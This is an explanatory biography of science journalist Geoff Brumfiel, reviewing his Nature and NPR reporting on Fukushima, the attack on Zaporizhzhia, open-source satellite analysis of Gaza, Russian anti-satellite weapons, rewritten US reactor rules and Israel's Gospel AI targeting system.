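# Geoff Brumfiel's career as a science reporter at Nature and NPR

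## Training in physics and eleven years at Nature, 2002 to 2013

Geoff Brumfiel is an American science journalist and a senior editor and correspondent at NPR, the US public radio network. He works on its science desk, which also covers health and the environment. He edits coverage of science and space and reports mostly on subjects that involve both science and national security, according to *Geoff Brumfiel*, a biography on the site of Michigan Public, an NPR member station. In June 2026, he and Nadworny covered SpaceX's stock-market debut in *SpaceX pulls off the largest initial public offering in global history* (Brumfiel and Nadworny, 2026).

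Before joining NPR, Brumfiel spent eleven years at the science journal Nature. He had earned a double degree in English and physics at Grinnell College in Iowa and a master's in science writing at Johns Hopkins University, according to *Geoff Brumfiel*, an NPR biography from his early days at the network. His first journalism job was at Focus, a website where the American Physical Society published short, readable accounts of new physics papers. He also wrote for New Scientist, a British weekly magazine, and ScienceNOW, the online news service of the journal Science.

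Nature built its reputation on research papers, which scientists write and independent specialists critique before the journal's editors accept them (peer review). The magazine's news section is separate. Its staff reporters interview people, read documents, ask outsiders to assess claims, and submit their copy to an editor instead of to referees. They can write about research that is unpublished or appears in a rival journal. All of Brumfiel's reporting for Nature was journalism of this sort, so a footnote to "Brumfiel, Nature, 2011" refers to a news story, even though it looks like a footnote to a scientific study.

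### Washington, then London

From 2002 to 2007, Brumfiel was Nature's Washington correspondent. He covered Congress, the George W. Bush administration, and the agencies that fund much of American science: NASA, the National Science Foundation, and the departments of Energy and Defense. Because the Energy Department also owns the laboratories that design US nuclear warheads, his beat included nuclear weapons as well as particle accelerators. He also wrote about subjects outside physics, including science and religious faith.

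Brumfiel's April 2005 article "Intelligent design: Who has designs on your students' minds?" is at the faith end of that range. Intelligent design is the claim that some features of living things need a designer to explain them, and its supporters wanted American schools to teach it alongside evolution. That January, a federal judge had ruled against stickers that warned pupils in Cobb County, Georgia, about the evolution in their biology textbooks. Nature's editors printed a parody of the stickers in the same issue as Brumfiel's story, which covered universities rather than schools. The National Center for Science Education, a US group that defends the teaching of evolution, described the four-page story in its *Warning* as a look at interest in intelligent design among college students, and especially at student clubs. The title is addressed to those students' teachers, many of whom read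 Nature.

In 2007 he moved to London as a senior reporter, and he stayed until 2013. He covered energy, space, climate and the physical sciences, and was part of the team that made Nature's award-winning podcast. He also contributed occasionally to American radio programmes, including Marketplace and Science Friday. His title varied slightly between sources. Scientific American's *Experts on Japan nuclear crisis answer questions from Nature readers*, from April 2011, gives it as Nature's "senior physical sciences correspondent". His work in London on a Japanese nuclear power station won him a prize.

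### Fukushima: what happened in the reactors

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude-9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan. The three reactors then running at the Fukushima Daiichi plant shut down automatically, which stopped the nuclear chain reaction. Radioactive by-products in the fuel keep giving off heat long after a shutdown, so the fuel still needed cooling water, and the pumps needed electricity. About an hour later a tsunami came over the sea walls, and the plant lost both its grid connection and its backup generators. Water levels in the reactors fell, and the fuel melted in all three. Steam reacted with the zirconium tubes that hold the uranium and produced hydrogen, which exploded and damaged the buildings. Radioactive material spread well beyond the site. According to *Fukushima Radiation Estimate Doubles, But Cancer Risk Lower Than Expected* (2012), an article from the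 US public television documentary series Frontline, the earthquake and tsunami killed nearly 16,000 people, and some 160,000 had to leave their homes.

While the crisis was still going on, Brumfiel reconstructed the first day at unit 1 hour by hour in *The Meltdown That Wasn't*. Because nobody could look inside the reactor, he worked from press reports, public statements and interviews with experts. He told readers this and presented his account as the most likely scenario, adding that it would probably be years before anyone knew exactly what had happened.

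The reconstruction is quite technical for a news story. Unit 1 had been producing 460 megawatts before the earthquake. Afterwards the fuel still gave off about 7 megawatts of heat, according to preliminary computer models from Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory. A cooling system that could run on steam and a little battery power had sprung a leak, and the operators probably did not know it. By 4 a.m. the pressure in the steel vessel around the fuel had reached 840 kilopascals, more than twice the operating limit. At some point the water dropped below the top of the fuel, the temperature passed 1,000 °C, and fuel pellets began falling to the bottom. If enough of them had piled up there, they could have restarted the chain reaction.

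Sea water was metres away, but the operators had no working pump. Somebody realised that they could use fire engines, which can pump water with their own power. The pressure in the core was too high for the engines to push water in, so on the afternoon of 12 March the operators vented gas from the containment vessel. An hour later gas exploded and blew the top off the building, injuring four workers. The operators began pumping sea water into the core at 8:20 that evening.

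Brumfiel concluded that the operators' decisions in the first 24 hours had probably averted a much greater catastrophe. That was a strong claim to make so early, and he relied heavily on one expert, Margaret Harding, a nuclear engineer who had spent two decades at General Electric, which designed the reactors. Harding doubted that the chain reaction would have restarted at all. The closing verdict, that the operators responded "pretty well", is also hers. Malcolm Sperrin, a medical physicist in Reading, said that if a blast had breached the containment vessel, which was unlikely, workers would almost certainly have received lethal doses.

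Later findings contradicted some of this, especially the headline. Nature's six-month review, which Scientific American ran as *Fukushima's Reactor Cores Still Too Hot to Open*, reported that by September experts believed the fuel had melted completely and that some or all of it had probably leaked through the steel vessel into the concrete below. Unit 1 was still hotter than 400 °C in late March, although Brumfiel had written that the sea water was letting the fuel cool to a safe temperature. In fairness, the article under that headline does describe a meltdown, though he thought it was partial and that the operators had stopped it in time.

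By April he was more pessimistic. In "Japan's long road ahead", on 5 April, he reported that experts could not agree on the state of the cores. Some thought molten fuel might have flowed into the outer concrete vessel, and others suspected that chain reactions were still going on. The opinions he gathered suggested that the clean-up would take longer than the 14 years needed at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979. Six days later, in "Fukushima set for epic clean-up", he wrote that the job would need "a Chernobyl-like effort". Penney (2012) noticed the change in *「サイエンス」「ネイチャー」両誌における福島原発事故評価*, an English-language survey of how Science and Nature assessed the accident. In Science, Richard Stone had also compared the accident to Three Mile Island in late March, and had thought the plant would probably not need a concrete tomb like Chernobyl's.

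Between those two articles, on 6 April, Brumfiel gave his own views when he answered readers' questions online with Jim Smith, an environmental physicist at the University of Portsmouth. In the edited transcript in Scientific American, Smith mostly takes the questions about food, travel and cancer, and Brumfiel those about the machinery. Brumfiel had looked up Windscale, the British site of a 1957 accident, and found that work there was still under way, so he guessed that this clean-up would last more than a decade, "Probably many decades". He thought a concrete tomb would be extremely difficult in an earthquake zone, since it would have to stand for decades or even a century. Five days later, in the 11 April article, he quoted nearly the opposite advice from Alan Johnson, a former head of Britain's Sellafield nuclear site, who thought the best bet was to seal the plant and wait a hundred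 years.

In the transcript, a reader also asked for the worst case at unit 1. He said the evidence for renewed fission was slim and that things appeared stable, then qualified this by adding that "we don't really know what's happening in the reactors". He was more confident about reports of a "neutron beam" at the plant, where he drew on his physics training. He suspected that "beam" was a mistranslation of "burst". He explained that neutrons are hard to detect, that the readings were low enough to be noise from the site's much stronger gamma radiation, and that the instruments were so far from the buildings that it was hard to see how neutrons would have reached them.

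### How much had escaped

Coverage then moved from the reactors to the fallout. Japan's nuclear regulator doubled its estimate of the radiation released, and the public radio station KCRW featured Brumfiel in a segment on whether the government had been honest with the public. In September, Cyranoski and Brumfiel (2011) reported in *Fukushima impact is still hazy* that chaos and bureaucracy were hindering efforts to measure the damage. David Cyranoski wrote from Tokyo and Brumfiel from London. Scientific American's reprint, *Fukushima Crisis Is Still Hazy*, opens with Tatsuhiko Kodama, head of the University of Tokyo's Radioisotope Center, shouting at Japan's parliament that neither the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), nor the government had given a definite figure for the release. Nearly 600,000 people had watched his speech on YouTube.

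In *Fukushima and Chernobyl Side-by-Side*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, the user gbrumfiel, presumably Brumfiel himself, used new Japanese government data to put Fukushima's caesium-137 fallout at about a fifth of Chernobyl's. Caesium-137 was the contaminant of greatest concern because it takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity. The comparison has held up fairly well. TEPCO's May 2012 estimate, which Frontline reported, was 900,000 terabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity), against 5.2 million for Chernobyl. That is about 17 per cent, although the estimate covers all radioactive substances, not just caesium.

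On 25 October 2011 Brumfiel reported a study that contradicted the government more directly. The analysis, led by Andreas Stohl of the Norwegian Institute for Air Research, covered the whole release. It suggested that the pools storing used fuel had been a significant source of caesium-137, which officials denied, and that prompt action could have prevented the release from the pools. Brumfiel sought an outside opinion from Lars-Erik De Geer of the Swedish Defense Research Agency, who found the work very valuable (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2011). Stohl's team had posted the paper for open peer review at another journal, and the review was not finished, so readers had good reason to treat the claim about the pools as tentative.

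### Doses and fear

Scientists can't determine how a plant's releases affected people from the releases alone, so they estimate doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit meant to track health risk. The average person gets 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays. Experts generally think a cumulative 100 mSv adds about half a percentage point to a person's risk of dying of cancer.

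In *FUKUSHIMA'S LEGACY OF FEAR*, a feature published in Nature on 8 March, just before the first anniversary of the accident, Brumfiel and Fuyuno (2012) reported on both radiation doses and the loss of public trust. The dose estimates, released on 20 February, covered 9,747 people from towns and villages near the plant. In the first four months after the accident, 99.3 per cent of them had received less than 10 mSv, roughly four years of natural background radiation, while about 70 people had received 10 mSv or more. The people covered were a small group compared with the 160,000 evacuees, so the estimates could not establish the doses of all those evacuated.

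Low estimates did little to calm people either. Brumfiel and Ichiko Fuyuno wrote about a man named Tao who had lost faith in the government, as many others had, and had begun acting on his own. Since the accident, Tao told them, "people haven't trusted scientists who receive funding from the government". This is a problem for health authorities, because a low estimate from official scientists may not reassure residents who distrust them, however good the measurements are.

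The article that won the prize, "Fukushima's doses tallied", appeared on 23 May 2012. Nature had access to unpublished findings from the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), and Brumfiel reported them together with new estimates for civilians from the World Health Organization (WHO). Discover's *Good news Fukushima radiation should not cause a rise in cancer cases* quotes the main figures. UNSCEAR had reviewed anonymised medical data on 20,115 TEPCO workers and contractors. Of these, 167 had received more than 100 mSv. Six had exceeded the 250 mSv that Japanese law allowed for emergency workers, and two of them, control-room operators, had received more than 600 mSv. Those two had not taken potassium iodide tablets, which help to keep radioactive iodine out of the body, but neither seemed ill.

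Civilian doses were far lower. The WHO put them at 1 to 10 mSv for residents outside the closed zones, except in two places where the range was 10 to 50 mSv, the industry news service World Nuclear News reported in *WHO on Fukushima doses*.

Discover's writer concluded that nobody expected a statistically higher rate of cancer, even among the workers. This is consistent with the "slight increase" in risk above 100 mSv. An extra risk of half a percentage point among 167 people means about one additional death, perhaps a little more given the highest doses. Thousands of the 20,000 workers will die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect one more. The risk is still real for a worker who received 600 mSv. Wolfgang Weiss, the chair of the UN committee, told Nature that if there was a health risk, it lay with the highly exposed workers.

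Brumfiel included an objection, again from Kodama, who thought international organisations should stop "making hasty reports based on very short visits to Japan". The complaint had some merit, since the UN findings were interim and outsiders could not yet read them in full. But Kodama was criticising the method, and he offered no dose figures of his own in the passage that Discover quotes. The article also covered mental health as well as cancer. Evelyn Bromet, a psychiatric epidemiologist at Stony Brook, New York, had seen results from Fukushima Medical University's survey of survivors, and told Nature that she had never seen questionnaires on post-traumatic stress like them. She said people were "utterly fearful and deeply angry".

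NPR's biography credits Brumfiel with a 2013 award from the Association of British Science Writers for his news stories about Fukushima. The association's *Award Winners 1966-2023* lists him as joint winner of that year's "Judges award for news", for "Fukushima's doses tallied". He shared the prize with Ian Sample of the Guardian, who had written about the discovery of the Higgs boson. Declan Butler, a colleague at Nature, was a runner-up.

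In January 2013 Brumfiel returned to the evacuees in a longer Nature feature, *Fukushima: Fallout of fear*, and this time the reporting included a trip to Fukushima prefecture. According to its summary, Japan had kept people safe from the physical effects of radiation but not from the psychological ones. In another Slashdot post, *Fukushima's Fallout of Fear*, gbrumfiel wrote that the evacuees had received very low doses but had high levels of anxiety and stress, and that researchers feared depression and substance abuse later on. Their health could suffer even if nobody developed cancer from the radiation.

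Some Slashdot readers objected that many people had lost their homes to the tsunami, so their distress should not count against the reactors. Another reader replied by quoting the feature, which was about the 210,000 residents who had fled the nuclear accident (a larger number than Frontline's 160,000). Their particular difficulty was that they did not know whether or when they could go back. A harder objection to answer was that the doses may have been low because people left, in which case they cannot show that the evacuation was unnecessary. But Brumfiel was claiming that fear and displacement had done harm, which could be true even if the evacuation was the right decision. He continued to cover the subject at NPR, following one displaced family for a radio report in March 2013 (Brumfiel, 2013).

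Later assessments mostly support Brumfiel's reporting on radiation. UNSCEAR (2017) reaffirmed the conclusion of its full 2013 report that doses were generally low, and a review in The Lancet, *Health effects of radiation and other health problems in the aftermath of nuclear accidents* (2015), found that displacing so many people had caused a wide range of health-care and social problems. The figures for workers have changed more. TEPCO raised its count of workers with thyroid doses of at least 100 mSv about tenfold, from 178, according to the trade magazine ISHN's *Radiation exposures creates thyroid cancer risk for 2000 Fukushima workers*. These doses are to the thyroid alone, so the new count does not contradict the figure of 167 in Brumfiel's article. Workers at the plant also continued to be exposed long after he stopped covering it for Nature. In the 15 years to March 2026, more than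 53,000 of them received over 5 mSv in a year, the level at which Japan considers compensation for leukaemia, according to Jiji Press' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation* (2026).

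## Reporting on nuclear sites, weapons and war at NPR

Brumfiel became a full-time correspondent at NPR in March 2013, covering physics, space and "all things nuclear", according to NPR's early biography. The biography highlights a radio story he recorded in villages near Fukushima that the nuclear accident had emptied. It also highlights one for which he followed a shipment out of Poland of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a research reactor or a bomb.

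From April 2016 to September 2018 he was an editor, overseeing coverage of basic research and climate science, but he still reported some stories himself. In April 2017 he looked at whether a North Korean nuclear weapon exploded in space could knock out much of the world's electricity. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control specialist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, thought it could not. Brumfiel then took up his present job as senior editor and correspondent, in which he covers a wide range of subjects. A list of his stories from November 2023 to April 2024, kept by the New York station WNYC, includes rocket launches, a solar eclipse and the death of the physicist Peter Higgs, as well as the war in Gaza.

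### Working from pictures anyone can get

Much of his war reporting uses open-source intelligence, which is drawn from material anyone can obtain, such as commercial satellite images, public video and social media posts. The method is most useful where reporters can't go. In the first weeks of the Gaza war, for example, journalists outside Gaza City could not get in, and the news agency AP noted that satellite companies were selling images as detailed as those once available only to a few governments.

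A reporter first has to obtain the images or video, then work out where and when they were recorded. Buildings and roads in the background can establish the location if they match a map or a satellite image. Satellite images come with a date, but a photo on social media may not, so the reporter looks for details in the photo that narrow down when it was taken. Earlier images of the same place show what has changed. Specialists can help identify a vehicle or a shell and explain why it might be there. Finally, the reporter has to tell the audience what the pictures can't show, such as events outside the camera's view.

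### The attack on Zaporizhzhia

On the night of 3 March 2022, Russian forces attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the largest in Europe. Frayer and Brumfiel (2022) covered the attack from Lviv and Washington as it happened, and quoted the Ukrainian foreign minister's warning that a disaster there would be "10 times larger" than Chernobyl. Meanwhile, the plant's security footage was streaming on its YouTube channel. Eight days later, Brumfiel, Rizzo and colleagues (2022) used the recording to reconstruct the battle in *Video analysis reveals Russian attack on Ukrainian nuclear plant veered near disaster*. Brumfiel shared the byline with Meredith Rizzo, Tien Le and Alyson Hurt, and Leone Hadavi, an analyst at the Centre for Information Resilience, helped them review all four hours and 21 minutes of video.

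The stream began just before 11:30 p.m. About ten armoured vehicles and two tanks moved slowly towards the plant from the south-east, using spotlights. About an hour and twenty minutes later, a Ukrainian missile disabled one of the tanks, and the two sides fought for roughly two hours. The Russians fired mostly at a training centre and the main administrative building, but also fired deep into the complex, towards the reactors. Near the end, soldiers fired five rocket-propelled grenades into the site, and one of them didn't kneel to aim. The fighting was largely over by 2:25 a.m. When fire engines arrived 25 minutes later, Russian troops apparently turned them back, although the training building was still burning.

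Grainy night footage shows the direction of gunfire more clearly than what it hits, so the team also used pictures taken afterwards. Energoatom, the state company that ran the plant, had posted photos of wrecked offices on Telegram. The reporters recognised the buildings outside one office window and worked out that the room was in the main administrative building. Through another window they could see a Russian flag, so the picture must have been taken after the assault.

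A short video from Energoatom showed what might have been a Russian shell on an elevated walkway, less than 250 feet (about 75 metres) from the Unit 2 reactor building. The object was too badly damaged to identify with confidence, though Hadavi thought it resembled ammunition that Russian tanks and armoured vehicles use. The walkway runs beside a building for handling radioactive waste that is less protected than the reactors. Tom Bielefeld, a nuclear security analyst in Germany, told NPR it was "a near miss".

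The team relied on officials for information about the rest of the damage. Ukraine's nuclear regulator had reported damage to the Unit 1 reactor building and a transformer at Unit 6, and had also reported two shells in the spent fuel area. The footage was consistent with these reports, showing the Russians firing in those directions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said the attack had also damaged two of the plant's four high-voltage lines.

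This was much more than the agency had first described. At a press conference on 4 March, its director-general, Rafael Grossi, had mentioned only one projectile, which hit the training building, and had said that the reactors' safety systems "were not affected at all". The analysis contradicted the first statement more clearly than the second. On air, Brumfiel said that he and his colleagues had found at least six other places that appeared damaged. He added that heavy containers protect the reactors, and that the more vulnerable equipment, such as power lines and cooling systems, had enough redundancy to avoid a meltdown. Edwin Lyman, a nuclear safety specialist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, said that if the staff had lost more equipment and could not reach the emergency backups, the fuel could have started to suffer damage within a couple of hours.

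The team could not tell whether the Russians were aiming at sensitive parts of the plant or shooting back at Ukrainians off camera. But Hadavi thought that the Russians had planned the assault, since they brought far more firepower than a scouting party would need, and that most of their fire was deliberate.

Rani Franovich, a former inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who had worked on its response to Fukushima, thought the whole report was alarmist. In *Take a Deep Breath*, a rebuttal on the website of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, Franovich argued that low-resolution night video was a poor guide to damage. Workers had since inspected the plant and found no effect on the safety systems. Two power lines still worked and a third was on standby, and the plant needed only one. The diesel generators could have run for at least seven days, and only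 one reactor was operating, at about 60 per cent power.

These are strong objections to the headline, because a plant with that many working backups was some way from a meltdown, but they are weaker objections to the reporting itself. Franovich also complained that none of it was new, and the regulator and the plant had indeed already reported much of the damage. But Grossi's account, not theirs, had shaped early impressions, and workers inspecting the plant afterwards could not show how the soldiers had behaved. The regulator also said that the fighting had effectively disabled two reactors, which is hard to reconcile with Franovich's view that the damage was inconsequential.

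### Gaza from above

In November 2023 Brumfiel and the visual journalist Daniel Wood used satellite images and eyewitness videos to track Israeli forces in Gaza, while the Israeli military was saying little about its plans. Their NPR report, *Satellites and social media offer hints about Israel's ground war strategy* (2023), included a contribution from Greg Myre in Tel Aviv. An image taken on 31 October by the satellite company Planet showed about two dozen Israeli armoured vehicles beside the main road south from Gaza City. The next day a European Space Agency satellite recorded signs of armour within about a kilometre of the coast. Together, the images and videos suggested that Israel was cutting the city off, and late on 2 November the Israeli military said it had done so.

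The reporters then tried to work out what the army would do next. Sean MacFarland, a retired US general, estimated from the images that Israel had a brigade of several thousand troops north-west of the city. Gian Gentile, a historian at the RAND Corporation and a retired colonel, said that controlling the city would take several divisions, each made up of multiple brigades. So the experts expected raids from the outskirts instead of a full occupation. In a radio conversation that day, *Open source analysis gives clues on Israel's ground war in Gaza*, Brumfiel (2023) explained that he had shown the pictures to MacFarland and others, and he attributed the forecast to them.

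He had weaker evidence for his claim that Israel's rules of engagement appeared to allow significant civilian casualties, since satellite images cannot show what orders were given. He relied on a large airstrike on the Jabalia refugee camp and the opinion of Marc Garlasco, a former UN war crimes investigator. The strike may well support the inference, but Israel said it had killed a Hamas commander and dozens of fighters there, and outsiders did not know what the officers who approved it had expected.

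A week later Brumfiel and Brent Jones, with contributions from Daniel Estrin and Linah Mohammad, reported a narrower finding in NPR's *Satellite images show Israeli forces hold ground around Gaza City's water facilities* (2023). They used dated images to locate military vehicles, and found that troops had reached a desalination plant by 30 October and a sewage works on 1 November. The basins at a second sewage works, near the border, appeared to have been drained, but they saw no sign of soldiers operating there. The military declined to comment. Garlasco pointed out that armies may hold such sites as long as they don't damage them, and that the soldiers' presence did not mean they were doing anything "nefarious".

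### What the pictures miss

Brumfiel had described the method's weaknesses the year before in NPR's *4 reasons why social media can give a skewed account* (2022), to which Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond contributed. Imaging satellites circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, photographing a strip of land as they pass, so each can photograph a given place only once a day. Satellites that take sharper images cover less ground, and ordinary cameras can't see through cloud. Planet partly overcomes these limits by using more than 200 satellites, but even a large fleet can miss moving troops.

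Companies also decide who gets the pictures and when. After the early Gaza reports, a Planet spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was delaying its high-resolution images of Gaza by 30 days to reduce the risk of misuse. Images that old can still document destruction but are not much help in following an advance.

Social media has different problems. Some posts are fake, such as a crude video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to lay down their weapons, while others pair a real picture with a false caption. Early in the war, people shared a photo of an injured child as if it came from Ukraine, but the photographer had taken it in Syria years earlier. Over seven million people watched a video of a woman showing how to start a Russian armoured vehicle that Ukrainians had supposedly captured. She was a Russian mechanic who had filmed herself for fun about a year before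 the invasion.

Even genuine footage can mislead, because people share whatever is exciting. Lewis, the arms-control specialist, told Brumfiel that a video of ten destroyed tanks shows only a small sample of what Russia has. Rita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, worried that viewers would see a few soldiers surrender and imagine mass desertion. Brumfiel himself added that this "doesn't seem to be the case". Columbia Journalism Review's *Ukraine, viral media, and the scale of war* made a similar point about the forty-mile Russian convoy heading for Kyiv, which was too large and slow to make a good clip.

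The method is still useful. *Experts worry about the accuracy of online posts* (Brumfiel, 2022), an earlier radio version of the piece, opened with Lewis's team watching a Russian unit near Belgorod on commercial satellites and then seeing the invasion on Google Maps before it began. But the team knew where to look, and specialists like Lewis spend hours matching videos of damage to satellite images and other reports.

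### A source nobody can check

On 14 February 2024 an official told NPR that Russia was developing a space-based nuclear capability that could target satellites. An official may know far more than a satellite picture could show, but readers can't inspect the official's evidence as they can a picture. In *Russia is developing nuclear capability to threaten satellites, source says*, Brumfiel (2024) acknowledged that ABC News, The Washington Post and others had the story first, and that it was unclear whether the device was a nuclear weapon or only nuclear-powered. The Carnegie Endowment's newsletter that day listed Tom Bowman as his co-author.

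In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon high above the Pacific. It knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away, and damaged numerous satellites over the following weeks. A bomb could threaten Starlink, the network of thousands of SpaceX satellites that Ukraine's army was using, but it would probably wreck Russian and Chinese satellites too. A reactor in orbit could instead power equipment to jam particular satellites. Brian Weeden, a specialist in space weapons at the Secure World Foundation, thought this was more likely than a bomb.

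NPR's *Russia is working on a weapon to destroy satellites* (2024) reported that the White House confirmed on 15 February that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon but had not deployed it. The White House kept the details classified. The Kremlin called the announcement a ploy to get funding for Ukraine through Congress. On air that day, Brumfiel (2024) went further than the article, saying the weapon was likely "some sort of nuclear power source". He noted that officials spoke of a "capability", not a bomb, that a treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and that James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, was somewhat sceptical that it was a bomb. He also relied on White House spokesman John Kirby's statement that the weapon could not attack people or cause destruction on Earth.

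He seems to have guessed wrong. The next day CNN reported that officials familiar with the intelligence had confirmed that the system involved a nuclear explosive device, according to the Arms Control Association. Kirby's words were weak evidence, since a bomb designed to destroy satellites isn't a weapon for attacking people on the ground either. PBS NewsHour had also described a possible nuclear-powered satellite, while The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote of a nuclear weapon, according to *Russian Nuclear Capabilities in Space Could Threaten the World's Satellites* (2024), from the risk consultancy RANE.

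### The rewritten reactor rules

On 28 January 2026, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that the US Department of Energy had overhauled its requirements for experimental reactors and shared the new versions with the companies building them, but not with the public. Brumfiel has the sole byline, and Arundathi Nair contributed.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of each reaching criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally oversees commercial reactors and works largely in public. The Energy Department regulates its own reactors, partly through internal directives called orders. It can legally change these without public comment, though it had traditionally published them. Its new pilot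 programme extended this system to commercial designs, including some outside the national laboratories.

NPR obtained copies of more than a dozen new orders, and Brumfiel did not say who supplied them. He also had an unpublished memo about the "Concierge Team" that would help each company through the approval process, and a recording of a June 2025 meeting at which officials told executives they would streamline the requirements. By NPR's count, the department had cut more than 750 pages from the orders, about two-thirds of their original length.

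The changes in wording and thresholds are better evidence than page counts, because an editor can delete a lot of repetition without changing a rule. Some of these changes appear in the January article, and others in the broadcast *The White House has quietly rewritten nuclear regulations, raising concerns* (Brumfiel, 2026) and a graphic in a later NPR report.

| Subject | Earlier orders | New orders |
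|---|---|---|
| Radioactive discharges into non-federal sanitary sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "should be avoided" |
| Groundwater | "must be protected" from contamination | Companies must consider "avoiding or minimizing" contamination |
| Trigger for an official accident investigation | A worker receives twice the legal dose | A worker receives four times the legal dose |
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages in total | One 23-page order |
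| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order that keeps some of the manual's text |

The department also dropped the requirement to assign an engineer to each critical safety system, and it dropped the principle that operators should keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is below the legal limit. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, told NPR that without this principle companies could use less concrete shielding and let staff work longer shifts, which would save money but might raise workers' radiation doses.

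Specialists disagreed about how bad this was. Lyman accused the department of taking "a wrecking ball" to nuclear oversight. Kathryn Huff, who ran its nuclear energy office under President Biden, thought the exposure principle was worth reconsidering because people had often applied it too strictly. But she regretted the weaker environmental rules and objected strongly to the secrecy. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had fired, also objected to the secrecy, saying it was a poor way to win public trust.

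The department replied that cutting unnecessary regulation would help innovation "without jeopardizing safety", and that it had removed no significant security requirements. It called the copies it had given companies early versions in an "iterative effort", and said it expected to publish the orders later in the year. Brumfiel pointed out that the copies NPR had seen were not marked as drafts and had "Approved" on their covers. The department also said its exposure standards "have not changed", which is hard to reconcile with a memo that month in which Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved ending the principle.

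Five days after the story, the department announced an exclusion that could spare advanced reactors a full environmental review. Trump's order had already required this, so Brumfiel's reporting can't have caused it. He covered the decision in NPR's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026), this time including a supporter, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute. Stein considered the exclusion appropriate for some of the reactors and doubted that public comments on an environmental statement would change much. NPR later clarified that each company would still have to ask for the exclusion, so the headline is too sweeping.

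The orders became public within a month, as the department told NPR in a letter answering its Freedom of Information Act request, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The department had already promised to publish them, so the request and the coverage may only have sped up their release. Readers could now check Brumfiel's comparisons for themselves. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, credited Brumfiel with breaking the story, although Lyman was one of the story's main critics of the rules and so not a neutral judge.

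In January Hanson had doubted that shorter rules would necessarily simplify the reviews, since companies might be less sure how to comply. The programme met its deadline anyway. Deployable Energy's Unity became the third reactor to reach criticality (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026), as Acharya and Tamborrino (2026) reported on 2 July in *Trump DOE hits its target on small nuclear reactors*. A fourth, Aalo-X, followed in a "zero-power" test, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (2026). Such a test produces almost no heat, so its success is weak evidence that the new rules would keep people safe in an accident at full power.

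## How artificial intelligence entered his reporting

On 2 November 2023 Brumfiel had a radio story about facial recognition software that can tell geese apart. Researchers had used the technology to track geese and other animals, and NPR headlined the story "Enhance! HORNK! Artificial intelligence can now ID individual geese". His satellite report on the ground war in Gaza came out the next day, according to WNYC. Six weeks later he wrote an article about AI that helps the Israeli military choose what to bomb.

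He also kept covering AI as ordinary science. He and Regina Barber discussed it on 28 December 2023 in a review of the year for Short Wave, NPR's science podcast. In 2024 he reported on a study of amateur writers. According to NPR's summary, those who used AI tools got higher ratings for creativity, but the group as a whole became less creative.

### The Gospel

Brumfiel (2023) described the Gospel, the Israeli military's AI targeting system, in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, published on 14 December, in the tenth week of the war. The system sifts intelligence data and recommends targets to strike. Satellite pictures were not much use for this story because they can't show who or what selected a ruined building as a target. He relied on the military's web posts, interviews with specialists, and a report about an earlier war. The military did not respond directly to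 his questions.

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence branch, developed the Gospel, which won an innovation award in 2020. Outsiders don't know exactly what data it uses, but Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, thought it probably included phone messages, satellite images, drone footage and seismic sensor readings. Other AI programs first collect and classify this material, according to Tal Mimran, a lecturer at Hebrew University who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting. The Gospel then recommends a target, which might be a fighter, a rocket launcher or a Hamas command post, and a human analyst decides whether to pass it on. Approved targets go to the air force, the navy, or ground commanders, who receive them through a phone app called Pillar of Fire.

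The article's best-known claim is about speed. Mimran said that 20 intelligence officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that he thought the Gospel and its associated programs could suggest around 200 in 10 to 12 days. That is one target every three to six days for the officers and 17 to 20 a day for the software, a difference of 50 to 120 times, so Brumfiel's "at least 50 times faster" follows from Mimran's estimates.

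The comparison is less convincing as a measurement, because Mimran was estimating and compared targets that officers had produced with suggestions that an analyst still had to review. His estimate may also come from an earlier war. Israel fought Hamas and Islamic Jihad for 11 days in May 2021, and press reports credited the Gospel with about 200 targets then, almost exactly Mimran's rate.

A rate of 20 suggestions a day also cannot account for the bombing in 2023. By its own count, the Israeli military had struck more than 22,000 targets since 7 October, or about 320 a day. At 20 a day, the Gospel would have supplied fewer than 1,400 of them. Either the software had become much faster since 2021 or most of the targets came from somewhere else. Brumfiel acknowledged that it was unclear how many targets AI was generating by itself. He did establish that Israel was striking at more than twice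 the daily rate of 2021, when the Gospel had supplied about 200 of 1,500 targets.

Misztal's group had studied the 2021 trial and found a flaw in the training data. The system had plenty of examples of targets that analysts had accepted but lacked examples of those they had rejected, because the military had not kept them. Such data does little to help software distinguish a real target from something similar, such as a civilian building that resembles a command post. The group promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. Misztal hoped the military had fixed it in the two years since, but didn't know.

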